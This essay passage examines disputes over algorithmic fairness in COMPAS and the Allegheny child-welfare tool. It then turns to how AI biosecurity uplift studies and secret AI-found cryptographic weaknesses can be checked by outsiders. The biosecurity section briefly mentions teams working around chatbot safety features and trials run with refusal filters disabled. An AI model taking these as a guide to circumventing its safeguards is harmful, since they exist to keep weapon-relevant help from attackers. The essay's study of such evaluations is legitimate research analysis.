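ProPublica replied point by point. It conceded that four of 10,985 records in one analysis were faulty but said leaving them out changed nothing. On base rates, it cited a regression that controlled for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

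Northpointe had complained that counting medium scores as predictions of crime inflated the false positive rates. ProPublica answered that Northpointe's own guide says supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. It added that the disparity was "starker" if only high scores counted, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. Later reanalysis of the data puts the false positive rates under this stricter cut-off at 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, compared with 42% and 22% when medium scores also count. The stricter cut-off therefore raises the ratio from about two to about three but shrinks the difference from 20 percentage points to 9, so ProPublica could cite the ratio and Northpointe the difference.

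In one of its answers, ProPublica wrongly concluded that a flagged white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black one. It relied on likelihood ratios, which measure how far a high score should raise an estimate of someone's risk above the starting point. The ratio was lower for Black defendants, but they had a higher starting rate of reoffending. ProPublica's own predictive values show that flagged Black defendants were more likely to reoffend than flagged white ones.

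### The appeal to professional standards

In September 2016 three criminal justice specialists, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, joined the dispute with *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They said they were not defending COMPAS in particular or the use of risk scores in sentencing. They thought data-informed tools might be less biased than judges deciding alone, and feared a faulty article would spoil a rare chance to use such tools to reduce the American prison population. Lowenkamp worked for the office that administers the federal courts and had helped test those courts' own risk tool for racial bias.

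Flores and colleagues made five criticisms of ProPublica's analysis. One was that ProPublica had tested the scales on the wrong population, because Northpointe had designed them for people on probation or parole. This is a good objection to Broward County's use of the scales on people awaiting trial, but a weaker one to journalists who wanted to know what happened to those people. Flores and colleagues explicitly left the county's practice aside. They also objected that ProPublica had reduced three risk categories to two, and that it had overstated its results by presenting a statistically doubtful one as a finding. The last complaint seems fair, but that result came from a separate analysis and does not affect the false positive rates.

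The remaining two criticisms concerned the meaning of bias. Flores and colleagues said that a difference in average scores does not make a test biased, and that there was already an accepted way to check for bias, set out in the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* from three American professional associations. Under this approach, a test is biased if the same score implies different outcomes for different groups. Flores and colleagues called ProPublica's failure to mention the standards "neither acceptable nor excusable".

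They applied this test to 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's files. Given one defendant whom police had rearrested and one whom they had not, COMPAS gave the higher score to the first about 70% of the time among Black defendants and 69% among white ones. Rearrest rates were also similar within each risk category:

| COMPAS label | Black defendants rearrested | White defendants rearrested |
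|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |
| All | 52% | 39% |

A given risk label corresponded to similar rearrest rates in both groups, and if anything it slightly understated the rate for Black defendants. COMPAS was therefore not biased by the professional standard. In the same article, Flores and colleagues also reported error rates close to ProPublica's, with false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants, and miss rates of 28% and 50% respectively. They rejected ProPublica's conclusion because their profession defines bias differently.

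They ended by suggesting that the journalists might have asked "a criminologist" and were better equipped to report research than to do it. The standards are useful because they stop analysts from choosing a definition of bias after seeing the results. But they record what people who design and study tests have agreed to count as bias, and defendants, who can spend months in jail because of a wrong prediction, took no part in that agreement.

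### Why the two definitions conflict

No amount of further analysis would have settled the disagreement, as an example shows. Suppose that 50% of group A and 40% of group B will reoffend. A tool catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, so its miss rate is the same for both. In each group, 60% of the people it flags do reoffend, so its predictive value is also the same.

| | Group A | Group B |
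|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 240 |
| All people the tool flags | 500 | 400 |
| People it flags who do not reoffend | 200 | 160 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 160/600 = 27% |

Group A has more wrongly flagged people and fewer non-reoffenders to divide them by. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016). If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *V* the predictive value and *M* the miss rate, then

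false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × (1 − *M*).

The formula follows from the definitions. The tool flags a share 1 − *M* of the reoffenders, and for each reoffender it flags, it also flags (1 − *V*)/*V* people who will not reoffend. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by the number of people who do not reoffend introduces the factor *p*/(1 − *p*). If *V* and *M* are the same for two groups but *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or flags no reoffenders at all.

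Making the false positive rates equal requires giving up something else. To lower group A's rate to 27% while keeping its predictive value at 60%, the tool would have to catch 200 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 300. The victims of the extra crimes may well live in the same neighbourhoods as group A. Alternatively, the tool could still catch 300, but then 69% of the people it flagged in group A would have to reoffend, so a flag would no longer mean the same thing in the two groups. The tool would also need to be better at distinguishing reoffenders from non-reoffenders in group A.

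The real figures fit the formula's prediction. In Flores and colleagues' counts, the false positive rate for white defendants is 22%. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and miss rate for them as for Black defendants, the formula gives a rate of 25%, still far below the 42% for Black defendants. So most of the 20-point gap follows from the difference in rearrest rates. Northpointe was right about where the gap came from, but ProPublica was also right that Black defendants had a higher false positive rate.

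The formula also cannot show what produced the rearrest rates. Flores and colleagues describe the rates as facts about defendants and the criminal justice system, not about the test, and list the reliance on new arrests among their study's limitations. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of the tool's "correct" predictions about Black defendants were predictions of police behaviour. Both sides used arrests because the county had records of them, but no calculation on those records could show whether the rates differed because of defendants' conduct or because of policing.

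### An error that both sides missed

Researchers used ProPublica's data to test new definitions of fairness, and it became perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field. Three years passed before *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported a serious mistake in it. Matias Barenstein, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, did the work independently of his job.

ProPublica's arrest records ended around 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two full years only if the county had scored them before April 2014. For people scored later, ProPublica dropped those who had not reoffended but kept those who had. The two-year dataset therefore wrongly included 998 reoffenders. Without them, the overall reoffending rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%.

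| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Miss rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

Correcting the mistake cannot change the false positive rate, because that rate counts only people who did not reoffend and the mistake added only people who did. The miss rate barely changes, because the extra reoffenders had similar scores to the other reoffenders. The predictive value falls considerably. In the corrected data, about half of the white defendants and 45% of the Black defendants whom COMPAS flagged did not reoffend within two years.

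ProPublica's main finding thus held after its error was corrected. The correction weakened figures of the kind its critics relied on, since a flag's predictive value is now lower for everyone and the gap between the groups grows from about four percentage points to six. Barenstein notes that both Northpointe and Flores and colleagues had used the files without noticing the problem, and remarks that subject expertise does not always lead to correctly processed data. He found the error by plotting how many people the county had scored each week, a check that anyone with the files could have made.

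### What the Allegheny tool scores

COMPAS's critics and defenders mostly compared how one tool treated two groups. Critics and defenders of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool also had to decide what to compare the tool with. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used it since August 2016 to help call screeners decide whether the county should investigate reports that a child may be neglected. The tool searches county records on everyone connected with a report, including past dealings with child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and mental health services, and produces a score from 1 to 20. It does not affect whether the county investigates allegations of abuse, because state law requires those investigations.

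A score of 18 or more in a household with a child under 16 triggers a "high-risk protocol" (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The county then investigates by default, though supervisors regularly override this. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. Before 2016, screeners had the same records but little time to read them, and by the county's count they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. Erin Dalton, the department's director, defends the tool on these grounds in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, saying nobody should have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information".

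The score estimates the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years. A removal, like an arrest, is an official action, and it is an imperfect sign of what happened in the family. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", which is a different and more persuasive description.

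The political scientist Virginia Eubanks criticised the tool in her book *Automating Inequality*, and the county disputed her account. In her reply, Eubanks (2018) quoted Dalton as telling her, "We definitely oversample the poor." The county's records show when a family relies on public services but not when it pays for its own therapist. Eubanks also said that the county had published the tool's variables but refused to give her their weights, so she could not work out how much each one raised a family's score.

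### The 2023 audit

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a rights group, later obtained what Eubanks had asked for: the weights for several versions of the tool and records of reports from 2010 to 2014. It examined them with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that applies statistics to human rights questions. Their audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, argues that choices the designers presented as technical were matters of policy.

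One such choice was to show screeners a single result for each household. The tool scores every child separately, but the screener sees only the highest score or a label based on it. In the audit's example, children aged 5, 10 and 15 have scores of 5, 10 and 18, and the report concerns only the youngest. The whole family falls under the high-risk protocol because of the teenager's score. Individual scores were spread fairly evenly between Black and other families except at the two extremes. With one label per household, the tool would have marked 33% of Black households as high risk and 20% of the others. Household size does not explain this difference, since Black households also scored higher than other households of the same size.

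The auditors then retrained the model without certain records. The county had judged the model by the same kind of measure that Flores and colleagues used, the chance that it ranks a child whom a court later removed from home above one who stayed. That chance was 73.9% with every variable and 73.7% without juvenile probation records, which affected 27% of the reports on Black households and 9% of the others. It was also 73.7% without any of the variables that mark people permanently, such as having ever been in the county jail. Using these records barely improved accuracy, so the designers needed some other reason to include them.

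Dropping the permanent markers would not have done much for racial equality either. Among reports that involved five or more people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of other households, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without the markers, the gap was still 15.6 points. The audit's evidence on household labels is therefore more damaging to the tool than its evidence on any one set of records.

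The auditors examined a version of the tool that the county had since replaced, though they believed several of the same choices still shaped its successor. They also measured what the tool would have recommended, and screeners often disagree with its recommendations. They declined to say whether the tool was "fair" because they doubted that such metrics could answer the question. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group made a stronger claim in the title of its own article, *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, as listed in *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, a page of links about the department.

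### The designers' study

The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when it published. That July, two of the tool's designers and a third researcher released *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023), a study of what happened to racial gaps after the county introduced the tool. They disclosed that the county had hired Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan to build the tool and still employed them on other projects. The county had not commissioned the study.

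The researchers used records of more than 100,000 reports made between 2010 and 2020. Screeners had always investigated a larger share of reports about Black children than about white children. Using a method called difference-in-differences, the researchers measured this gap before and after August 2016 and attributed the change to the tool. The method assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool, and they found no obvious sign that it was already changing. To study what happened after an investigation began, they also used allegations of abuse as a comparison. The county investigates all of those with or without the tool, so a wider change in policing, drug use or policy should have affected those cases too.

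The gap in investigations was 10.9 percentage points before the tool and narrowed by 2.0 points, or about a fifth. Among reports with the same risk score, and after adjusting for other differences, it narrowed by 2.7 points from 5.9, or 46%. Among families the county had investigated, the gap in opening a case narrowed by 5.6 points (91%), and the gap in removing a child within three months narrowed by 3.1 points (77%).

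These findings are consistent with the audit. The ACLU compared the tool's recommendations for Black households with those for other households, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues compared people's decisions with and without the tool. A tool can label Black families high risk more often than other families and still leave a smaller racial gap than screeners did without it.

The county's summary of the research quotes the 46% figure and omits the smaller one, a fifth. The 46% figure compares families with the same score, which assumes that the score is the right measure of risk. Rittenhouse and colleagues say that such gaps are probably unwarranted if the tool predicts equally well for both groups. The auditors dispute that it does. They found signs that the tool ranked Black families less accurately, and they argue that removals partly reflect the agency's bias. If they are right, treating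 families with the same score alike would preserve some of that bias.

The gap can also narrow without harm falling. The tool appears to have narrowed the gap in investigations largely by leading the county to investigate more white families with high scores. Those investigations help the children if they prevent neglect, but hurt the families if they are needless. The study gives two possible explanations for the narrower gap in removals. The county may have found trouble earlier and helped Black families at home, or the tool may have flagged Black families who were never likely to lose a child and whom screeners would otherwise have left alone. The study does not claim that families were better off.

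Other research gives the designers some support. The county's summary cites a separate evaluation that also found narrower gaps, and a trial in Larimer County, Colorado, that randomized screeners' access to a similar score. In the trial, the racial gap in investigations fell by half, and fewer children went to hospital with injuries. Randomization makes this better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but the trial tested a different tool in a different place. An earlier evaluation, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), found that the Allegheny tool made no significant difference to how consistently 11 screeners handled different racial groups, but that was probably too few screeners to detect one.

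How much these tools matter depends on whether staff follow them. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in between. They were unlikely to change a decision to match a score, arguing that the tool relied on old data and did not account for context. This fits the Allegheny results, where the effect on investigations was greatest at the top of the scale.

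### Families' objections

The county has responded more readily to researchers than to families. Its 2024 summary describes a study in which 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, discussed such tools in small groups. They said that the tools widened surveillance and perpetuated racism, that the money would do more good if it went to families, and that affected families should have more say. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote that their concerns about the county's tool "did not appear justified" and noted that nobody had shown the participants the evidence on racial gaps.

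That evidence is a fair reply to the complaint about racism. It does not address whether the money should go to families or who should take part in the decision, since neither complaint rests on a mistaken belief about data. Brian Wynne's criticism of officials who treat every public objection as a misunderstanding of risk applies closely here.

One family's case shows how little affected families can check. In 2021 Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have disabilities, took their seven-month-old daughter to hospital because she was not eating enough, and the county took her into custody. According to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, their lawyer says a caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The county says caseworkers never see the score after the decision to investigate. An ACLU lawyer knew of no agency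 that tells parents their score, so the Hackneys could not easily show which account was right, let alone whether their disabilities had affected the result.

The audit makes their suspicion reasonable but does not confirm it. When records were otherwise identical, the alleged perpetrator's history of mental health treatment raised the score by up to three points. Putnam-Hornstein replied in the ABA Journal that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, on paper or by computer, that leaves out parents' mental health and substance use. She added that the tool is "advisory only". Her first point shows that the practice is common, but a common practice can still be unlawful discrimination.

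The Hackneys' lawyer filed one of several complaints to the US Department of Justice that Associated Press (2023) reported. Associated Press also reported that the department was investigating whether the county discriminated against disabled people. The department declined to discuss the matter with the ABA Journal. In late 2023, the parents were still seeing their daughter only on short visits. Oregon dropped a similar tool in 2022 after questions about its effect on Black families. Allegheny County kept its tool, and in late October 2026 the county's website still described it as part of how staff handle reports.

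### Where the counting stopped

Careful analysis did settle some disputes. The Broward data show that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and that defendants with the same risk label were rearrested at roughly the same rate in both groups. In Allegheny, it would be hard to argue that the tool needed juvenile probation records to be accurate, or that it widened the racial gap in investigations.

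Equal predictive value across groups lets a judge read a score the same way for every defendant, while an equal false positive rate means that people who would not have reoffended are equally likely to be wrongly flagged, whatever their group. Choosing between them means deciding who should bear the errors. A defendant might also object to being jailed for a crime nobody has yet committed, even if the tool's errors fell equally on every group. In Allegheny, officials had to weigh needless investigations against missed neglect, and decide whether a parent's old jail record should count indefinitely. An outside review found the tool ethically appropriate, chiefly because it was more accurate than what came before, but that settles how long a jail record should count only if accuracy matters most.

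Training may influence which questions people notice. *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* (2024) observes that researchers from computer science and statistics tend to measure racial disparities in an algorithm's output, while those from fields such as political science, journalism and the study of racism tend to ask what the algorithm does to society. ProPublica's journalists are an exception, because they measured a disparity.

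The case for competence holds up well here if competence means skill rather than credentials. It took a statistician to explain why the two sides could not agree and an economist to find the bad records. Criminologists who told the journalists to consult a criminologist had missed those records, and the journalists had misread a likelihood ratio. Collins and Evans would expect this, since they give credentials almost no weight. Their distinction between technical and political questions also fits. Chouldechova's formula shows the trade-offs of each definition of fairness, but knowing it gives her no more right than a Broward resident to choose between them.

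Affected people have their strongest claim to a say in that choice, but they hardly took part in it. After the first article, journalists, a company and researchers carried on the argument over COMPAS. Parents in Allegheny did ask what the county should do with its money, and got an answer about racial gaps. They also have some evidence of their own. The Hackneys' account of what the caseworker said bears on whether only the screeners see the scores, and the county's data may have no record of such a conversation.

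Every correction in the COMPAS dispute depended on access to data. Florida's records law allowed the journalists to get their data without Northpointe's consent, and because they published it, opponents could challenge their analysis and Barenstein could find their mistake. In Allegheny, the county controls the records, and it gave them to both the ACLU and the designers it had paid to build the tool. Neither is a neutral judge, since the ACLU campaigns against such systems and the designers have a reputation to protect. Both described their methods in enough detail for a critic to find the weak points, but a critic who wanted to rerun either analysis would have to ask the county for the data.

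## Who can check a biosecurity claim when evidence is withheld?

Matias Barenstein could find the mistake in the COMPAS data because ProPublica had published its files. Researchers who test whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon often cannot publish theirs. The test questions describe steps towards a weapon, a full set of correct answers comes close to instructions, and a record of where the model helped most would show an attacker how to use the model. Biosecurity researchers call this an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if published.

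Withholding the evidence may be the responsible choice, but it limits what outsiders can object to. A virologist who can't see the questions or the marking scheme can't argue that the questions were too easy or that the marking ignored useful partial knowledge. If the researchers do not name the model, nobody else can repeat the test. The Cambridge review board of 1976 faced less of this problem, because hearing how a laboratory contained its organisms put nobody at risk.

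Secrecy can also distort the published record. Researchers can safely report that a model gave no help, but a detailed report that it helped a great deal might be dangerous. If they withhold alarming results more often, the published evidence will look more reassuring than the full evidence, and outsiders will not know by how much.

### Two experiments from January 2024

Two early experiments compared people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran the first at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, and reported it in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Teams playing attackers planned a biological attack. Walsh (2024), who reviewed both experiments for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes 15 teams of three people, each working on one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had one chatbot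 and another team had a different one, so only four teams used each chatbot in the main comparison. Outside evaluators judged none of the plans likely to succeed, and their scores showed no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a chatbot.

RAND wrote in its summary that the existing generation of models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh quotes a stronger claim from the published results, that language models "do not increase the risk", and objects that the experiment measured only planning. The summary's wording is easier to defend, because an experiment with four teams per chatbot could have missed a sizeable effect.

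Partway through, the researchers noticed that some teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features, and added a team with long experience of language models. It scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. Its members were also good at interpreting academic literature, and the researchers concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had access to a chatbot. One extra team is too few to separate skill with chatbots from skill in general. RAND did not say which chatbots it had used, so outsiders could not investigate further.

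OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported the second experiment, on 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use the company's GPT-4 model. Participants attempted five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks, and its experts marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

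GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant. The biologists also had a special version of GPT-4 that does not refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain may have come from that version rather than from their training. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI did not offer that version to the public.

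### The dispute over a correction

OpenAI withheld the tasks and marking schemes, apart from one example, but it published its raw results, so outsiders could dispute the statistics. Walsh reports that critics objected to OpenAI's correction to the threshold for statistical significance. Without the correction, the results would have been significant.

Researchers use such corrections when they make many comparisons at once. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce a result at least that large less than 5% of the time. Under this rule, a study that makes ten independent comparisons has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. Researchers commonly divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.5% in this example. This reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss.

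OpenAI had a reason to correct for multiple comparisons, since it had compared two groups of people on several measures and tasks. But the critics were right to ask for the uncorrected result as well, because a missed effect could cost lives, while a false alarm leads to some unnecessary precautions. OpenAI acknowledged that with only 100 participants, the study could detect only very large effects. It also warned against relying on significance alone and concluded that the unrestricted GPT-4 might help experts find information about biological threats. Its interpretation was therefore closer to the critics' than the phrase "not statistically significant" suggests.

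Walsh could also criticise the marking, because OpenAI had explained one of the marking rules. Under that rule, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for correct later steps, and could score the same as someone who knew nothing. But without the participants' answers, Walsh could not tell how often this had happened or whether it had hidden some of the help GPT-4 gave.

### Compared with what?

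In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that warnings about the misuse of models anyone can download and run should address marginal risk, meaning how much an open model adds to the danger that already exists from closed models and older technologies such as search engines. They looked at research on several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that most of it did not clearly assess marginal risk.

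*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of the analysis they proposed:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Outsiders can raise a useful objection without secret knowledge by asking whether a chatbot's frightening answer is also easy to find on the web. The RAND and OpenAI experiments both addressed this question by including participants who had only the internet. OpenAI found that participants could locate dangerous information online more easily than it had expected, which supports including such a comparison group.

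Weak evidence of added risk does not show that the added risk is small. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, since they call for more empirical research and expect the risk to change as models and defences improve. Their six-step framework is also hard to carry out in public for biology, because a precise description of the threat and an honest list of gaps in the defences would help an attacker. A specialist might complete all six steps and be unable to publish the most convincing ones. Readers could then assume that the analysis was never done.

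Comparing each new model only with the one before it can hide a growing risk. If each model raises an attacker's chance of success by a fifth over the previous model, no single release looks alarming, but after five releases the chance is about two and a half times what it was (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, shows the total increase.

### Who raises the alarm

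In the disputes over face analysis and COMPAS, outsiders alleged harm and companies defended their products. With biological weapons, companies themselves often say their products could cause harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but said it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require the safeguards.

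A company can reasonably add safeguards when its tests cannot rule out a disaster. But the claim "we could not rule it out" is very hard to refute, because a weak test would also fail to rule it out. Critics can engage with the claim properly only if the company says in advance what result would reassure it.

Several of the best-known doubts about the evidence came from machine-learning researchers, such as Sayash Kapoor at Princeton and Rishi Bommasani at Stanford. This partly reversed the usual roles, but not all non-profits were raising the alarm, and RAND produced the most reassuring result of 2024. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose users include many people worried about catastrophic risks, publicised it in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*. The writer had probably passed on earlier claims that the danger was real, and thought it important to spread a negative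 result as well. Walsh thought both studies sounded more reassuring than their evidence allowed.

The two sides also overlap, and people who doubt the published evidence may still support precautions. Kapoor and Bommasani were in the writing group for the international report by Bengio and colleagues, alongside Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on biosecurity.

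Some objections have been about a tester's beliefs. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was helping to develop standards for these experiments, appointed Paul Christiano to a leading post in its AI safety institute. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Walsh cites reports that employees were outraged and feared for the agency's objectivity. Strong prior beliefs do not show that Christiano would misread a result, but they are a good reason to fix the method of analysis before seeing the data, whether the tester believes the risk is grave or negligible.

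### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By 2025 language models were outperforming experts on some written tests of biology. Laboratory work also takes manual skill and practical judgement, which people usually acquire through practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 critique of developers' biological evaluations, by Ho and Berg of the research group Epoch AI, for the point that written tests do not capture hands-on skill. The 2026 paper describes earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, as rare and either short or very small, with ten participants or fewer.

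Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions and no human help with the science. Their five tasks stood in for parts of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

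The main question was how many people would complete the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is too small to be meaningful, since one more success in the AI group would have nearly erased it.

Other results point towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a later analysis, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

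So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Before the trial, subject specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. They overestimated both rates. This was a small test of expert judgement, but few others exist on this question.

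AI specialists object that novices in experiments like this may not know how to get the most from a model. RAND's experienced team gives this objection some support. In the laboratory trial, participants received only four hours of training with language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A convincing trial needs the expertise of biologists, who know what competent laboratory work looks like, and of people who work with language models, who know what a competent user can get from them. In Collins and Evans's terms, both are kinds of contributory expertise.

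The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some tasks, and did not ask participants to combine them into one project. They say the results should not be treated as a worst-case estimate. The trial used models from mid-2025, which much more capable ones have since replaced. It is good evidence against the claim that those earlier models turned untrained people into competent virus-makers, but it gives little reassurance about a trained biologist, or about a novice using a model from late 2026.

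An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the study and authorised its publication. Two of the funders each had a representative on the board: Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers. The funders had no authority over the design, and nothing suggests they influenced the findings. Still, readers have to trust that the same board would have found a way to release an alarming result.

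### Secret findings in cryptography

In December 2026 a similar dispute broke out over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Outsiders had been able to examine Anthropic's earlier findings in this field. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, described two new attacks its researchers had found with an AI model, neither of which affected any system in use. One was against HAWK, a method of digitally signing messages, and the other against a weakened form of the common cipher AES.

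*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, compares how people can check two of Anthropic's cryptographic results. The HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so Anthropic could share the code and anyone could confirm that it recovered secret keys. The AES attack only reduced the work an attacker would need, which is harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof, but a human expert often has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

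The later findings stayed secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the US government about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*, while the companies said nothing in public, outsiders had to rely on vague posts by employees and on researchers who claimed to have seen the results.

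Official statements on 2 December did not clear this up. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA's own notice that day described the discoveries as "a significant threat" to the encryption that protects sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may be consistent, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but the public had no evidence to judge whether they were. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price.

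Three days later the two companies confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new federal standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. They urged everyone to adopt those standards sooner. The companies named no algorithm and said they would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when".

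The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, made this argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), where she also accepted that researchers may need to keep a dangerous finding confidential while others prepare a defence. She objected to slowing discovery itself. She attributed the strength of modern cryptography largely to decades of open inquiry and independent review, and wanted AI companies and security agencies to coordinate with the cryptographic research community. The joint statement describes close work with the government but mentions no review by outside cryptographers. Goldwasser's article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

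The government was considering going further. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, says the NSA had drafted rules that could require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at important findings. The same people said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused research at the agency's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions. The security expert Christopher Soghoian replied that foreign companies would do the research instead, and that there was no way to maintain a monopoly over math.

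A clearance rule would change who can object as well as who can do research. Someone without a clearance could still call the policy unwise but would have no way to show that the NSA had exaggerated the danger. The rule could also stop people from working on the problem at all, whereas in 1982 the Department of Defense blocked finished papers. One of the sources told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work once the government classified it.

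Cryptography has two advantages over biology. First, a company that can forge a digital signature can prove it by signing messages that a sceptic chooses, without revealing how. This may not work for the December findings if an attack would need enormous computing power, but the company could perhaps demonstrate the attack on a smaller version of the system. No one can safely give a comparable demonstration of a biological weapon. Second, organisations can replace their cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, and once most organisations have done the same, publishing the old weakness will do much less harm. People cannot replace their bodies, so biological findings may have to stay secret much longer.

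### How outsiders could check more

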